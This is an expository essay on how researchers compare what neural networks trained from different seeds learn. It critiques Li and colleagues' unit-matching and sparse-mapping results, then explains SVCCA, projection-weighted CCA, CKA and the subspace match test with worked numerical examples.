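The errors under strong penalties provide a better check. After the scaling, each unit accounts for only $1/S$ of the vector's squared length, so the penalty weighs $S$ times as heavily against it as in the single-predictor example. If no Net1 unit has a correlation above $S\lambda$ with a given Net2 unit, all the weights for that Net2 unit should go to zero. At a penalty of 10<sup>−1</sup>, this threshold is 9.6 in conv1 and higher in the other layers. No correlation can exceed 1, so these maps should predict only the mean. Their errors range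 from 0.477 to 0.517, which fits a mean-only score of 0.5 and rules out a score of 1.

The errors at the next-strongest penalty, 10<sup>−2</sup>, are also consistent with this. The threshold at that penalty is 0.96 in conv1, so a few nearly identical pairs could keep a nonzero weight, but it is at least 2.56 in the other four layers. The errors in those four layers are within 0.004 of their values at 10<sup>−1</sup>, while the conv1 error is 0.033 lower.

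With 0.5 as the mean-only score, we can convert the errors into shares of variance explained. The last column below gives a lower limit on the share explained by the simplest alternative, which predicts each Net2 unit from its single partner in the one-to-one matching. A partner with correlation $r$ explains a share of $r^2$, and the average of these squares is at least the square of the average correlation. We calculated all the figures in this table from the published errors and correlations, and Li and colleagues did not report them.

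| Layer | All units, no penalty | All units, best penalty | One partner per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 66% | 68% | at least 44% |
| conv2 | 26% | 33% | at least 26% |
| conv3 | 13% | 23% | at least 20% |
| conv4 | 4% | 15% | at least 12% |
| conv5 | 3% | 13% | at least 15% |

The shares are uncertain by a few percentage points because the mean-only scores vary around 0.5. In conv5, for example, the map without a penalty had an error of 0.484, slightly worse than the 0.477 of the map that should have had no weights.

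The unpenalized conv1 map explains about two thirds of the variance in Net2's activations, and the unpenalized conv4 map explains about 4 percent. A fully trained map should do at least as well as the best single partner, because a map that can use all 384 units can also put weight on just one. The last column shows that the unpenalized maps for conv3, conv4 and conv5 did clearly worse than the best single partner, which suggests they were not fully trained. The low conv4 figure is therefore not strong evidence that the networks learned different things.

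### Why a mild penalty lowers the error

In every layer, a mild penalty gives a lower error than no penalty. In conv4, a penalty of 10<sup>−4</sup> lowers the error from 0.478 to 0.423. A penalty can't improve the best possible fit to the training data, because a map trained without one could have the same weights. The unpenalized maps either overfitted their training images or were not fully trained.

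Overfitting is unlikely unless the training used a very small set of images. Each conv1 prediction has 96 adjustable weights, and a single image provides 3,025 positions to fit them on. Each conv4 prediction has 384 weights and only 169 positions per image, but 4,500 training steps would provide about 760,000 positions even with one image per step. Neighboring positions resemble each other, so they count for less than independent samples, but there are still far too many for 384 weights to fit by accident.

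Incomplete training explains the numbers better. Li and colleagues trained the weights with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts them in small steps using a few images at a time. A linear prediction problem like this one has an exact solution that can be found without such steps, and according to Caffe's documentation, gradient descent is certainly not the best way to find it.

A mild L1 penalty may have helped by clearing out leftover initial weights sooner. In Li and colleagues' notebook, the code for reading the training logs includes a sample line in which the error starts at 1.016, about twice the mean-only score. We would expect this if the initial weights produced predictions that varied as much as the targets but were unrelated to them, since the error would then be half of 1 + 1. If training began this way, training had to remove the effects of the initial weights as well as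 learn useful ones. Gradient descent is slow to remove a weight that adds only a little error, while an L1 penalty shrinks it at a constant rate. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, though they did mention that the optimization might have found a poor map as one possible reason for the high errors.

This weakens their main comparison. The sparse maps predict nearly as well as the dense ones, and they inferred from this that a few units are enough, but the dense maps were worse than they should have been. A fully trained dense map might explain much more of the variance, and the loss from using only a few units would then be larger than in the table. In conv1 the error probably wouldn't change much, since the best penalty improves on no penalty by only 0.008. In conv2 the difference is already 0.035, and more training might widen it.

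The effect of a given penalty also varies more between layers than Li and colleagues assumed. They wrote that the scaling made it roughly the same everywhere. By the rule above, a penalty of 10<sup>−3</sup> removes single predictors with correlations below about 0.10 in conv1, 0.26 in conv2 and conv5, and 0.38 in conv3 and conv4. The average best correlation in conv4 is 0.37, so this setting would remove most of that layer's useful weights. That would explain why the conv4 error rises almost to its mean-only value.

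### How much a few units predict in conv1 and conv2

The chosen conv1 model uses an average of 4.7 units per prediction and explains about 53 percent of the variance. One partner per unit explains at least 44 percent, and the dense map explains 66 percent. Going from one unit to about five therefore adds at most nine percentage points, although the model would explain more if the penalty didn't also shrink the remaining weights.

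The chosen conv2 model is less convincing. Its error of 0.392 means it explains about 22 percent of the variance, less than the 26 percent or more that a single freely weighted partner explains. Shrinkage probably accounts for much of the shortfall. Refitting the surviving weights without a penalty would have measured how much, but Li and colleagues did not report such a test. The penalty left an average of 2.5 predictors in the model, but this does not show that so few units can predict a conv2 unit well.

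The count of predictors is also uncertain. The paper displays two Net2 units in conv1 and describes three Net1 units as the only ones needed to predict each. The notebook lists the three weights for one Net2 unit as 0.352, 0.265 and 0.008. All the units have the same scale, so the prediction depends almost entirely on the first two. The third is listed because the notebook displays any weight more than 100 times the median, and the median is close to zero when most weights are. If Li and colleagues used a similar rule for their averages, the average of 4.7 predictors includes some that hardly matter.

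### What the poor maps in conv3 to conv5 leave open

The mapping layer's linearity contributes to the high errors in the later layers, in addition to incomplete training and real differences between the networks. The layer predicts activations after rectification, and two networks can compute from exactly the same information and still produce rectified outputs that no linear map can convert into each other.

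For example, let two quantities $u$ and $v$ each be 1 or −1, independently and equally often. Net1 has the units $\max(0, u)$ and $\max(0, v)$, and Net2 has the unit $\max(0, u + v)$, which outputs 2 when both quantities are 1 and 0 otherwise. Either Net1 unit alone linearly explains one third of the Net2 unit's variance. The best linear prediction from both explains only two thirds, even though $u$ and $v$ determine the outputs of all three units. Li and colleagues suggested that mapping layers with several hidden layers might do better, and such a map could explain the remaining third in this example.

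There is also evidence that later layers share more information than these errors suggest. Accuracy fell by only three points when Lenc and Vedaldi stitched two ImageNet networks together at conv4. More recently, Mai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, summarized earlier work as finding that networks trained on the same data from different initializations can be stitched together with a negligible drop in accuracy. But networks can be stitched well even if their individual units don't match.

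### Grouping units by their mapping weights

If two Net2 units each depend on the same two Net1 units, the four units are a candidate for a few-to-few mapping, in which a small group in one network corresponds to a small group in the other. Li and colleagues call this kind of mapping many-to-many. They looked for such groups in the sparse conv1 map using hierarchical agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the two most closely linked units or groups.

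The method starts from a table with a row and a column for every unit of both networks, 192 in conv1:

$$B = \begin{bmatrix} I & W \\ W^{T} & I \end{bmatrix}$$

$W$ holds the mapping weights, $W^{T}$ is $W$ with its rows and columns exchanged, and $I$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. According to the notebook, Li and colleagues first replaced each weight with its absolute value, so a strong negative weight counted as a strong link.

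As an example, the method can group two Net1 units, a and b, with two Net2 units, x and y. The map predicts x with a weight of 0.6 on a and 0.5 on b, and y with a weight of 0.1 on a and 0.4 on b. The largest weight is between a and x, so the method merges them first. The link between two groups is the average over all pairs with one unit from each group. The link between b and the new group is therefore the average of 0 (b with a) and 0.5 (b with x), or 0.25. The link between b and y is stronger, at 0.4, so they merge next. The last step merges the two pairs, whose average link is 0.15.

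In conv1 this takes 191 merges and produces a tree with the 192 units as its leaves. Li and colleagues noted that most of the smallest groups contain one unit from each network, and they regarded these units as most predictive of each other. However, the structure of $B$ guarantees this pattern. All entries between different units of the same network are zero, so two single units that merge at a link above zero must come from different networks, even if the weights are random. The table also contains only the weights for predicting Net2 from Net1. Testing whether the units predict each other equally well in the opposite direction would require a second map, which Li and colleagues mentioned as an alternative but did not use.

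The larger groups are more informative, because the method doesn't force several units from each network to join at a high average weight. The paper shows two groups from conv1 and describes each as a four-dimensional subspace spanned by four units in each network. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a group of units' activation vectors. The notebook also shows two sets of eight units, each made up of eight consecutive leaves of the tree. The first set has four units from each network, and the second has five from one network and three from the other.

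### Spectral clustering of the correlations

The other grouping method, spectral clustering, uses the activation correlations and needs no mapping layer. Li and colleagues stated in the abstract of their 2015 workshop paper, before they added the mapping layer, that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the particular units that span them. The conclusion about local and distributed codes first appeared in the 2016 version.

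The method treats every unit of both networks as a point in a graph, so conv2 has 512 points. It connects two units with an edge if their correlation exceeds a threshold, and uses the correlation as the edge's weight. Li and colleagues give a threshold of 0.2 for conv2. Edges connect units within each network as well as between the networks. A good grouping has heavy edges inside the groups and only light ones between them.

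To find one, the method computes the graph's Laplacian, $L = D - W$. Here $W$ is the table of edge weights, and $D$ has each unit's total edge weight on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If we give every unit $j$ a number $f_j$, then

$$f^{T} L f = \sum_{\text{edges}} w_{jk}\,(f_j - f_k)^2$$

The sum is small when strongly connected units have similar numbers. Suppose the edge between a and x has weight 0.9, the edge between b and y has weight 0.8, and the only other edge, between x and b, has weight 0.25. If a and x get the number 1 and b and y get 0, the sum is 0.25, because only the weak edge connects units with different numbers. If only a gets 1, the sum is 0.9.

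The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues are the equal-length, mutually perpendicular assignments with the lowest objective values. Li and colleagues used the first $k$ eigenvectors to give each unit $k$ coordinates, which places strongly connected units close together. They then grouped the units with k-means, which starts with $k$ random centers, assigns each unit to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its units, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

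They set $k$ to 40 for conv1 and 100 for the other layers. Because the random starting centers left some groups much larger than others, they split large groups again. In conv2, they split any group with more than 12.8 units, which is 5 percent of the layer's 256. The five layers ended up with 43, 113, 130, 155 and 131 groups.

One of their examples from conv2 contains units 89, 90, 134 and 226 of Net1 and units 2, 39 and 83 of Net2, all of which respond to green objects. As in their hypothetical example of face units, any one-to-one matching must leave at least one of the four green units in Net1 without a partner from the green group in Net2. Another conv2 example contains three units from each network that respond to red and magenta objects. In conv1, they found groups of edge filters at the same angle and groups of color filters.

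These examples come from the groups with the highest similarity between the networks. Other groups contain units from only one network, so their between-network similarity is zero by definition. For conv3, conv4 and conv5, Li and colleagues plotted the similarities of only the first 100 groups so that the nonzero values would be easier to see. If all the omitted groups have a similarity of zero, as this explanation implies, then at least 30 of the 130 groups in conv3, 55 of the 155 in conv4 and 31 of the 131 in conv5 contain units from only one network.

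Describing a mixed group as a "subspace" also overstates the evidence. Suppose two Net1 units and two Net2 units each output the sum of a shared green signal and their own independent signal, all with equal variance. Every pair of these units has a correlation of 0.5, so spectral clustering would put all four together. But the best weighted sum of the Net1 units explains only a third of the variance of either Net2 unit. The two pairs share one signal but span different two-dimensional subspaces. Neither clustering method tests whether two groups span the same subspace. Other researchers tested this formally in 2018.

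### The conclusion about local and distributed codes

Li and colleagues concluded from the matching and the sparse maps that conv1 and conv2 use a mix of local and slightly distributed codes. A unit with a good one-to-one partner suggests a local code, because training produced the same unit in both networks. When a unit has no such partner but a few units in the other network predict it well, this suggests a code distributed over those few units.

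This is the middle of their three possible outcomes. There would have been evidence against it if every unit had a close partner, or if the error had risen steeply as soon as the penalty removed weights.

For conv1, the evidence against a fully distributed code is fairly good. Most units have a close partner, and most of the mapping weights can be zero with almost no loss of prediction accuracy. For conv2, the evidence for slightly distributed codes is weak, because even the best map leaves about two thirds of the variance unexplained. Support for the "slightly distributed" half of the conclusion can come only from units that lack a close partner but can still be predicted well from a few units. Li and colleagues reported only average errors, so we can't tell how many such units there are.

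Another objection is that a few-to-one map can arise without a distributed code if units within one network are correlated. In the example with the green signal, one Net1 unit explains a quarter of the variance of a Net2 unit, and two together explain a third. Averaging two noisy copies of the same signal improves the prediction, so the map gives weight to both units, although each detects green on its own. In the earlier example where $b_1 = a_1 + a_2$, by contrast, the two predictors are uncorrelated, each explains half the variance, and exact prediction requires both.

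Two nonzero weights could indicate two similar detectors or one feature spread over two units. The correlation between the predictors and the accuracy gained by adding the second one would help to distinguish these cases. Li and colleagues had computed the correlations within each network, but they did not report them for the units their maps selected. They described the green group as units "learning the same feature" in different numbers, which fits several similar detectors better than one feature spread over several units.

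Both explanations probably apply to some units. Edge filters at the same angle are likely to be correlated, and conv1 has many of them, so redundancy could account for part of the 4.7 predictors per unit. If so, the networks' code is more local than Li and colleagues concluded, with a varying number of copies of each feature.

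## Comparing whole layers instead of single units, 2017–2019

After Li and colleagues' results, several researchers stopped trying to match single units and instead compared the subspaces that whole layers span. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio explained why most directly in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018). Citing Li and colleagues, they wrote that networks are hard to compare largely because they reach apparently distinct solutions in which one-to-one mappings of units are difficult to find.

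Later work built on singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues introduced in *SVCCA* (2017). Yosinski co-wrote both that paper and the convergent-learning study. SVCCA gives two layers a similarity score without pairing their units or training a mapping layer, so it is fast enough to compare every layer with every other.

### How SVCCA works

SVCCA represents each unit by its activation vector, the list of the unit's outputs over a fixed set of images. With 10,000 images, the vector has 10,000 numbers. The vectors of all the units in a layer span the layer's subspace. To compare the same convolutional layer in two networks, Raghu and colleagues joined a channel's outputs at all positions into one long vector, so a unit is again one channel.

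SVCCA next applies a singular value decomposition to each layer. This replaces the units with an equal number of new directions, each a weighted sum of units. The directions are uncorrelated and are ordered from largest variance to smallest. SVCCA keeps the top directions that together explain 99 percent of the variance and discards the rest as probable noise. For example, if a layer has two units with equal variance and a correlation of 0.99, their sum carries 99.5 percent of the variance and their difference 0.5 percent, so SVCCA keeps only the sum.

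The paper's appendix gives a slightly different rule, which keeps enough directions to account for 99 percent of the sum of the singular values. Singular values are proportional to standard deviations, so this rule would keep both directions in the example.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then compares what remains. It looks for one weighted sum in each layer such that the two correlate as strongly as possible:

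$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,s}\ \mathrm{corr}\left(\sum_i w_i x_i,\ \sum_j s_j y_j\right)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the directions kept from the two layers. CCA then finds the next best pair of sums, which must be uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until one layer has no directions left. The SVCCA similarity is the mean of the pairs' correlations. Li and colleagues' mapping layer had to reproduce the second network's individual units, whereas CCA can mix units within each network.

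Raghu and colleagues used an example to show why CCA alone is not enough. Layer A has 50 dimensions, and layers B and C have 200 each, of which 50 match A perfectly. The other 150 are noise in B but useful in C. CCA gives the same correlations for A with B as for A with C, although A contains everything useful in B but only a quarter of what is useful in C. Removing low-variance directions before applying CCA distinguishes the two cases if the noise has low variance.

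### Shared directions in networks from two seeds

Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network from two random initializations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used SVCCA to find the directions shared by the two copies. They then projected a layer's output onto the top few of these directions, discarding the rest of the output, and measured the network's accuracy without retraining.

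For a fully connected layer of 512 units, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. Subspaces made of randomly chosen units, or of the most active units, needed far more dimensions to match that accuracy. So most of what this layer contributes to one network's accuracy lies in a small subspace that also appears, at least approximately, in the other network.

The result doesn't show that these directions are useful because they recur. Raghu and colleagues tested them against sets of single units, but a single network's highest-variance directions might have worked as well. In a related compression experiment, they got better results from comparing a layer with the network's own output scores than with a second network. A layer near the output also has only ten classes to separate, which may not take many dimensions.

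Their other experiment tested whether the shared directions line up with individual units. They projected the layer onto its top 20 directions, then projected the result onto the 100 units that mattered most to those directions. They found that these 100 units could not preserve the accuracy that the 20 directions gave, and inferred that each direction is spread over five or more units on average.

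The arithmetic is sound if no other choice of 100 units would have done better. But the spread is weak evidence about whether the code is local, because we should expect spread-out directions even when every unit has a perfect partner. If the second network had exactly the same units as the first, every canonical correlation would be 1. Any set of uncorrelated directions in the subspace would then be an equally good answer, so CCA would usually return mixtures of units. If the units were also correlated with each other, CCA could not return them individually, because its directions must be uncorrelated.

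*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA* (Raghu, 2017) illustrates its method with two CIFAR-10 networks. The two most active units of one had no clear counterparts among the two most active units of the other, while the top SVCCA directions were almost identical. This comparison makes the units look less alike than a proper matching might, because the most active units are poor candidates for a match, as Li and colleagues' activation statistics had shown.

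Raghu and colleagues also compared the two trained networks layer by layer. They found that the first and last layers were similar and the middle layers less so, and described this as support for Li and colleagues' findings.

### Weighting the directions

Morcos and colleagues objected to taking a plain mean of the correlations. Networks don't use all of a layer's dimensions, so weighting every direction equally typically underestimates how similar two layers are.

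Morcos and colleagues found evidence for this by comparing a layer during training with its own final state. Many of the canonical correlations were still changing after the network's accuracy had reached its final level. They then separated the 100 directions that had settled early from the 100 that had settled least. The early ones stayed stable for the rest of training, while the others kept varying and were interpreted as noise.

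Their solution, projection-weighted CCA, gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity. If $h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical direction of the first layer and $z_j$ is the activation vector of its unit $j$, the distance between the layers is

$$d = 1 - \sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \sum_j \left|\langle h_i, z_j\rangle\right|$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. For example, if two directions have correlations of 0.9 and 0.1, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted similarity is 0.74 and the distance is 0.26. The plain mean would be 0.5. The distance can change if the two layers swap roles, because the weights come from the first layer only.

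In a test with artificial data, Morcos and colleagues gave two layers of 200 units a known number of shared dimensions and filled the rest with weak noise. As the shared part shrank, the plain mean fell sharply and the weighted mean changed little. SVCCA fell less than the plain mean but more than the weighted mean.

### Networks that generalize and networks that memorize

A network can learn to classify its training images even if their labels are random, but it has to memorize the labels, and what it learns doesn't help it classify new images. Morcos and colleagues used random labels to test whether the similarity between networks depends on their having something general to learn.

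Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with random labels, using the same random labels for all five. Every network reached almost zero error on its training images. According to Google Research's blog post about the study, *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018), networks in the same group differed in their initial weights and in the order of the training data. Morcos and colleagues averaged each channel over all positions before comparing layers, so their results concern how strongly a feature appears in an image, not where it appears.

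In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar, whatever labels they had learned. Morcos and colleagues suggested that any labeling of photographs requires features such as edge detectors. In the later layers, the generalizing networks were clearly more similar to each other than the memorizing ones were. Two memorizing networks that had learned identical labels were still as dissimilar as a memorizing network and a generalizing one.

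Networks within each group gave nearly identical final outputs on the training images, as they had to with so few errors, but only the generalizing networks also agreed on test images.

The photographs and the architecture seem to be enough to make the early layers converge, but the later layers become more alike when the labels follow a real pattern. The blog post interpreted this as a sign that there are more ways to memorize a set of images than to generalize from it. Even so, the distances between generalizing networks in the later layers were well above zero, and Morcos and colleagues called the networks' solutions "quite diverse".

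### Wide and narrow networks

Morcos and colleagues also varied the number of units. They multiplied the width of every layer by one of 13 factors, from 0.25 to 7, and trained five networks at each width. To keep the comparison fair, they always compared 128 randomly chosen units from the final layer, which is as many as that layer had in the narrowest networks. These are the approximate distances:

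| | Narrowest networks | Widest networks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| After training | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Wider networks converged to more similar solutions. Width made little difference before training, so this effect comes mostly from learning. The first row also provides an untrained baseline, which Li and colleagues' study lacked. Expressed as similarities, the untrained networks score 0.33 to 0.37 and the trained ones 0.53 to 0.72, so more than half of the trained networks' score is present before training.

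The distance between networks had a correlation of −0.96 with their test accuracy. Morcos and colleagues suggested that this distance, which can be computed from training images alone, might predict accuracy on new images. But wider networks were both more accurate and more similar to each other, so width alone could explain the correlation. The result doesn't show that more similar networks are more accurate when they all have the same width.

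In a separate comparison, 200 networks with the same architecture fell into five clusters based on the distances between them. The clusters corresponded to the learning rate (the size of the steps in training), though many of the networks had similar accuracy. Two runs that differ in more than the seed may therefore be less alike than two that differ only in the seed.

### What a rotation hides

Like stitching errors, these scores can't show whether single units recur. Suppose Net1 has two uncorrelated units, $a_1$ and $a_2$, with equal variance, and Net2 has

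$$b_1 = 0.8\,a_1 + 0.6\,a_2, \qquad b_2 = -0.6\,a_1 + 0.8\,a_2$$

This is a rotation of the two axes by about 37 degrees. The best one-to-one matching pairs $b_1$ with $a_1$ and $b_2$ with $a_2$, both at a correlation of 0.8. But CCA can undo the rotation by taking linear combinations of Net2's units. The sum $0.8\,b_1 - 0.6\,b_2$ equals $a_1$, and $0.6\,b_1 + 0.8\,b_2$ equals $a_2$, so both canonical correlations are 1.

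SVCCA and the weighted measure therefore give a rotated layer the same perfect score as a reordered one.

The gap grows with the size of the layer. With 64 uncorrelated units of equal variance, a rotation can leave every unit correlated at only ±0.125 with each unit of the other network. One-to-one matching would then show almost no similarity, although every canonical correlation would still be 1.

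Morcos and colleagues presented this property as an advantage. In one demonstration, they built a small recurrent network whose activations only rotated at each step. CCA scored the activations at all steps as equivalent, while ordinary distance measures mostly didn't. The property is useful for comparing the information in two layers, but not for testing whether the same units form again.

A low score is more informative about units than a high one, which doesn't show whether they all match. If every unit had a perfect partner, every canonical correlation would be 1. The later layers of generalizing networks are some distance apart, so not all of their units have perfect partners.

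### The objection to linear invariance

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued that CCA is insensitive to too many differences, even for comparing whole layers. Its score stays the same under any invertible linear map, including rotations and maps that stretch some directions and shrink others.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" (2019) proved that any similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations of a layer's activations becomes useless when the layer has at least as many units as there are images. With three images, for example, a unit's activations add up to zero after subtracting the mean, so the activation vectors of all possible units lie in one plane. Any two units that aren't proportional to each other span that plane. Two layers with two such units each therefore span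 the same subspace and get a perfect score, whatever the units detect. This can happen in practice, because some convolutional layers have more units than there are training images if each position counts as a separate unit.

They also argued that a comparison of layers should account for how much variance each direction has. Gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions, and they found that the directions with the most variance are similar in networks trained from different seeds. CCA gives low-variance directions as much influence as high-variance ones.

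They proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), which doesn't change when a layer is rotated or when all its activations grow by the same factor, but does change when only some directions grow. It measures how similar each pair of images is within each network, then compares the two resulting tables. In its linear form, this is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert_F\ \lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert_F}$$

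Here $X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' activations, with one row per image, one column per unit, and each unit's mean subtracted. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator is the sum of squared covariances between every unit in one network and every unit in the other, up to a constant factor that cancels. CKA uses nearly the same table as one-to-one matching, but sums over all of it instead of choosing one entry per row.

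To see the difference from CCA, suppose that $a$, $b$ and $c$ are uncorrelated signals with equal variance and that Net1 has the units $5a$ and $b$. Net2 shares either the large signal or the small one:

| Units of Net2 | SVCCA | Weighted CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5a$ and $c$ | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.998 |
| $5c$ and $b$ | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.002 |

SVCCA gives both versions of Net2 the same score. The weighted measure separates them, and CKA separates them almost completely. But CKA also gives a score of 1 to the rotated pair of units described above. The four correlations in that example are 0.8, 0.6, −0.6 and 0.8. Their squares add up to 2, the same total as for two perfect matches and two zeros. CKA therefore can't show whether single units recur either.

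### Recognizing the same layer in another network

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on a task with a plausible right answer. They trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different initializations. For each layer of one copy, they checked whether a measure rated the layer at the same depth in another copy as the most similar. With nine candidate layers, guessing would succeed about 11 percent of the time.

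| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| Weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

The CCA score is far below chance, so some wrong layers must consistently score as more similar than the right one. For SVCCA, Kornblith and colleagues also tried cutoffs other than 99 percent, and none revealed the order of the layers.

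This weakens the earlier SVCCA evidence that the middle layers of such networks have little in common. It doesn't show that they are very similar, because the test checks only whether the right layer scores higher than the others, which could happen at a modest level of similarity. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks agreed mainly in the directions in which their activations varied most, and that the shared part had far fewer dimensions than the full layer. In the last layer before the output scores, it had about ten, the same as the number of classes.

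Like Morcos and colleagues, they found that wider networks were more similar to each other, as measured by CKA. Early layers approached a perfect score at smaller widths than later layers did. Early layers were also similar between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, but much less similar to the layers of untrained networks.

Whether the CCA measures failed depended on the type of network. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers, the architecture now common in language models. They had trained these networks to translate English into German. All the measures picked the right layer from the 12 candidates far more often than guessing would. In one version of the test, weighted CCA was right 88.5 percent of the time and linear CKA 78.6 percent.

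Later work supported the criticism of CCA but also found faults in CKA. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that random variation between initializations can outweigh the CCA differences between even distant layers of a network. CKA did poorly in some of the paper's tests, while an older measure, the Procrustes distance, did consistently well. The Procrustes distance is the error that remains after rotating one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible.

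The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes how moving a single image's activations can reduce the CKA between two identical layers almost to zero without making the classes harder to separate. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that CKA can also be spuriously high, depending on the ratio of units to images. A CKA value near 1 or near 0 is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, unless researchers also know what value CKA gives for comparable networks that share nothing.

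### Individual differences between seeds

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues asked the same question with a method from neuroscience. They trained ten copies of a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, changing only the initial weights and not even the order of the training images. The copies' accuracies ranged from 84.4 to 85.9 percent.

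For each layer of each network, they measured how much the activations differed between every pair of 1,000 test images, which gives 499,500 distances. They defined the consistency of two networks as the squared correlation between their lists of distances. Consistency was high in the first layer and fell steadily with depth, to 44 percent in the last. In a different seven-layer network, it fell to 71 percent. Changing the initial weights reduced consistency about as much as training on entirely different images of the same classes.

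The size of the drop depends on the distance measure. The 44 percent comes from a correlation-based distance, while Euclidean distance gave 74 percent for the same layer. Both percentages declined with depth.

Mehrer and colleagues then looked for the source of the disagreement. When they averaged the activations for each class and compared only the distances between the ten averages, the last layer's consistency was 88 percent. The networks arranged the classes in much the same way but placed individual images differently within each class. Training for classification does little to constrain those positions, because any arrangement that keeps the classes apart is enough to classify the images correctly.

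Mehrer and colleagues also followed networks of one width during training and found that consistency was high after the first pass through the training images and fell as accuracy rose. Morcos and colleagues found that more accurate networks were more alike, but they compared fully trained networks of different widths, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

Mehrer and colleagues also trained ten copies of a later version of AlexNet on ImageNet photographs. Consistency was lowest, at 62 percent, in fc6, the first fully connected layer, and was 84 percent in the layer before the output. All five convolutional layers scored higher than fc6, including conv4, where Li and colleagues had found a partner above 0.5 for only 8 percent of units.

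These percentages measure different things, and the images came from ten distinct classes, which probably raised the agreement between distances. Still, we would expect this contrast if networks trained from different seeds represent largely the same images as similar but divide that information differently among their units. The distances don't show whether small groups of units correspond exactly, which another research team had tested in 2018.

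## The subspace match test of 2018 and its negative result

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether groups of units in two networks span the same subspace. Li and colleagues' clusters had suggested this but not shown it. John Hopcroft is the last author of both studies. Wang and colleagues called the earlier methods "somewhat heuristic" and replaced them with a formal definition of a match and algorithms for finding matches. They found almost no matches in most convolutional layers.

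### What counts as a match

Like SVCCA, the test represents each unit by its activation vector. Wang and colleagues compared the subspaces spanned by groups of these vectors because a unit in the next layer first computes a weighted sum of the outputs it receives. If a group in Net1 and a group in Net2 span the same subspace, any weighted sum of the first group equals some weighted sum of the second, so both groups provide the same information to the next layer.

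The subspaces of two real groups will hardly ever coincide exactly, so the definition includes a tolerance ε, which is at least 0 and less than 1. Let $z_v$ be the activation vector of unit $v$. A group $X$ from Net1 and a group $Y$ from Net2 form an ε-approximate match if

$$\mathrm{dist}\left(z_x,\ \mathrm{span}(z_Y)\right) \le \varepsilon\,|z_x| \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } X, \qquad \mathrm{dist}\left(z_y,\ \mathrm{span}(z_X)\right) \le \varepsilon\,|z_y| \ \text{ for every } y \text{ in } Y$$

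The distance is the length of what remains of a unit's vector after subtracting the closest weighted sum of the other group's vectors. With ε = 0.1, the remainder can be at most a tenth of the vector's length. With ε = 0, the two subspaces must be identical.

The condition applies in both directions and to every unit in both groups. Li and colleagues' mapping layer was a less strict test, since it only predicted Net2 from Net1 and they judged it by its average error.

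### The maximum match and the simple matches

Merging two matches always gives another match. Adding units to a group never shrinks its subspace, so no unit in the other group ends up farther from it. The union of all matches is therefore a match, which Wang and colleagues call the maximum match. Their similarity score for two layers is the number of units in the maximum match divided by the number of units in both layers.

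A high score doesn't show whether single units correspond, because the maximum match could be one large group that only matches as a whole. Wang and colleagues therefore defined a simple match as a non-empty match that isn't a union of smaller matches. Their decomposition theorem states that every match is a union of simple matches. This follows because any match that isn't simple can be split into smaller matches, and those can be split in the same way until only simple matches remain. The splitting must end because each group has a finite number of units.

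One of their examples has two units in each network and activation vectors over just two images:

$$x_1 = y_1 = (1, 0), \qquad x_2 = (0, 1), \qquad y_2 = (1, 1)$$

The units $x_1$ and $y_1$ are identical, so they match on their own. But $x_2 = (0, 1)$ and $y_2 = (1, 1)$ don't match on their own, because the closest multiple of $y_2$ to $x_2$ is (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a remainder of length about 0.71. Since $x_2 = y_2 - y_1$ and $y_2 = x_1 + x_2$, all four units together form an exact match.

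For small ε, these are the only two matches, and both are simple. The group of four contains the matching pair, but it isn't a union of smaller matches because no smaller match includes $x_2$ or $y_2$. So one simple match can lie inside another, and removing the smaller from the larger can leave two units that don't match.

Wang and colleagues proposed using the sizes of the simple matches to judge how closely two networks' representations match in detail. Many one-to-one simple matches would mean the networks learned very similar units. If all the simple matches were large, it would be reasonable to say the networks learned different representations, "at least in details".

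### How the algorithm deletes units

To find the maximum match, the algorithm starts with all the units of both layers. It deletes every Net1 unit that lies too far from the subspace of Net2's units, then every Net2 unit that lies too far from the subspace of the Net1 units that are left. It repeats both steps until no unit fails. (The printed version compares the distance with ε and not with ε times the vector's length, which agrees with the definition only for vectors of length 1.)

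The algorithm never deletes a unit in the maximum match, because the other units it depends on to pass are still present when the algorithm tests it. The units left at the end all pass, so they form a match, which must be the maximum one. Each round except the last deletes at least one unit, so the number of rounds stays manageable.

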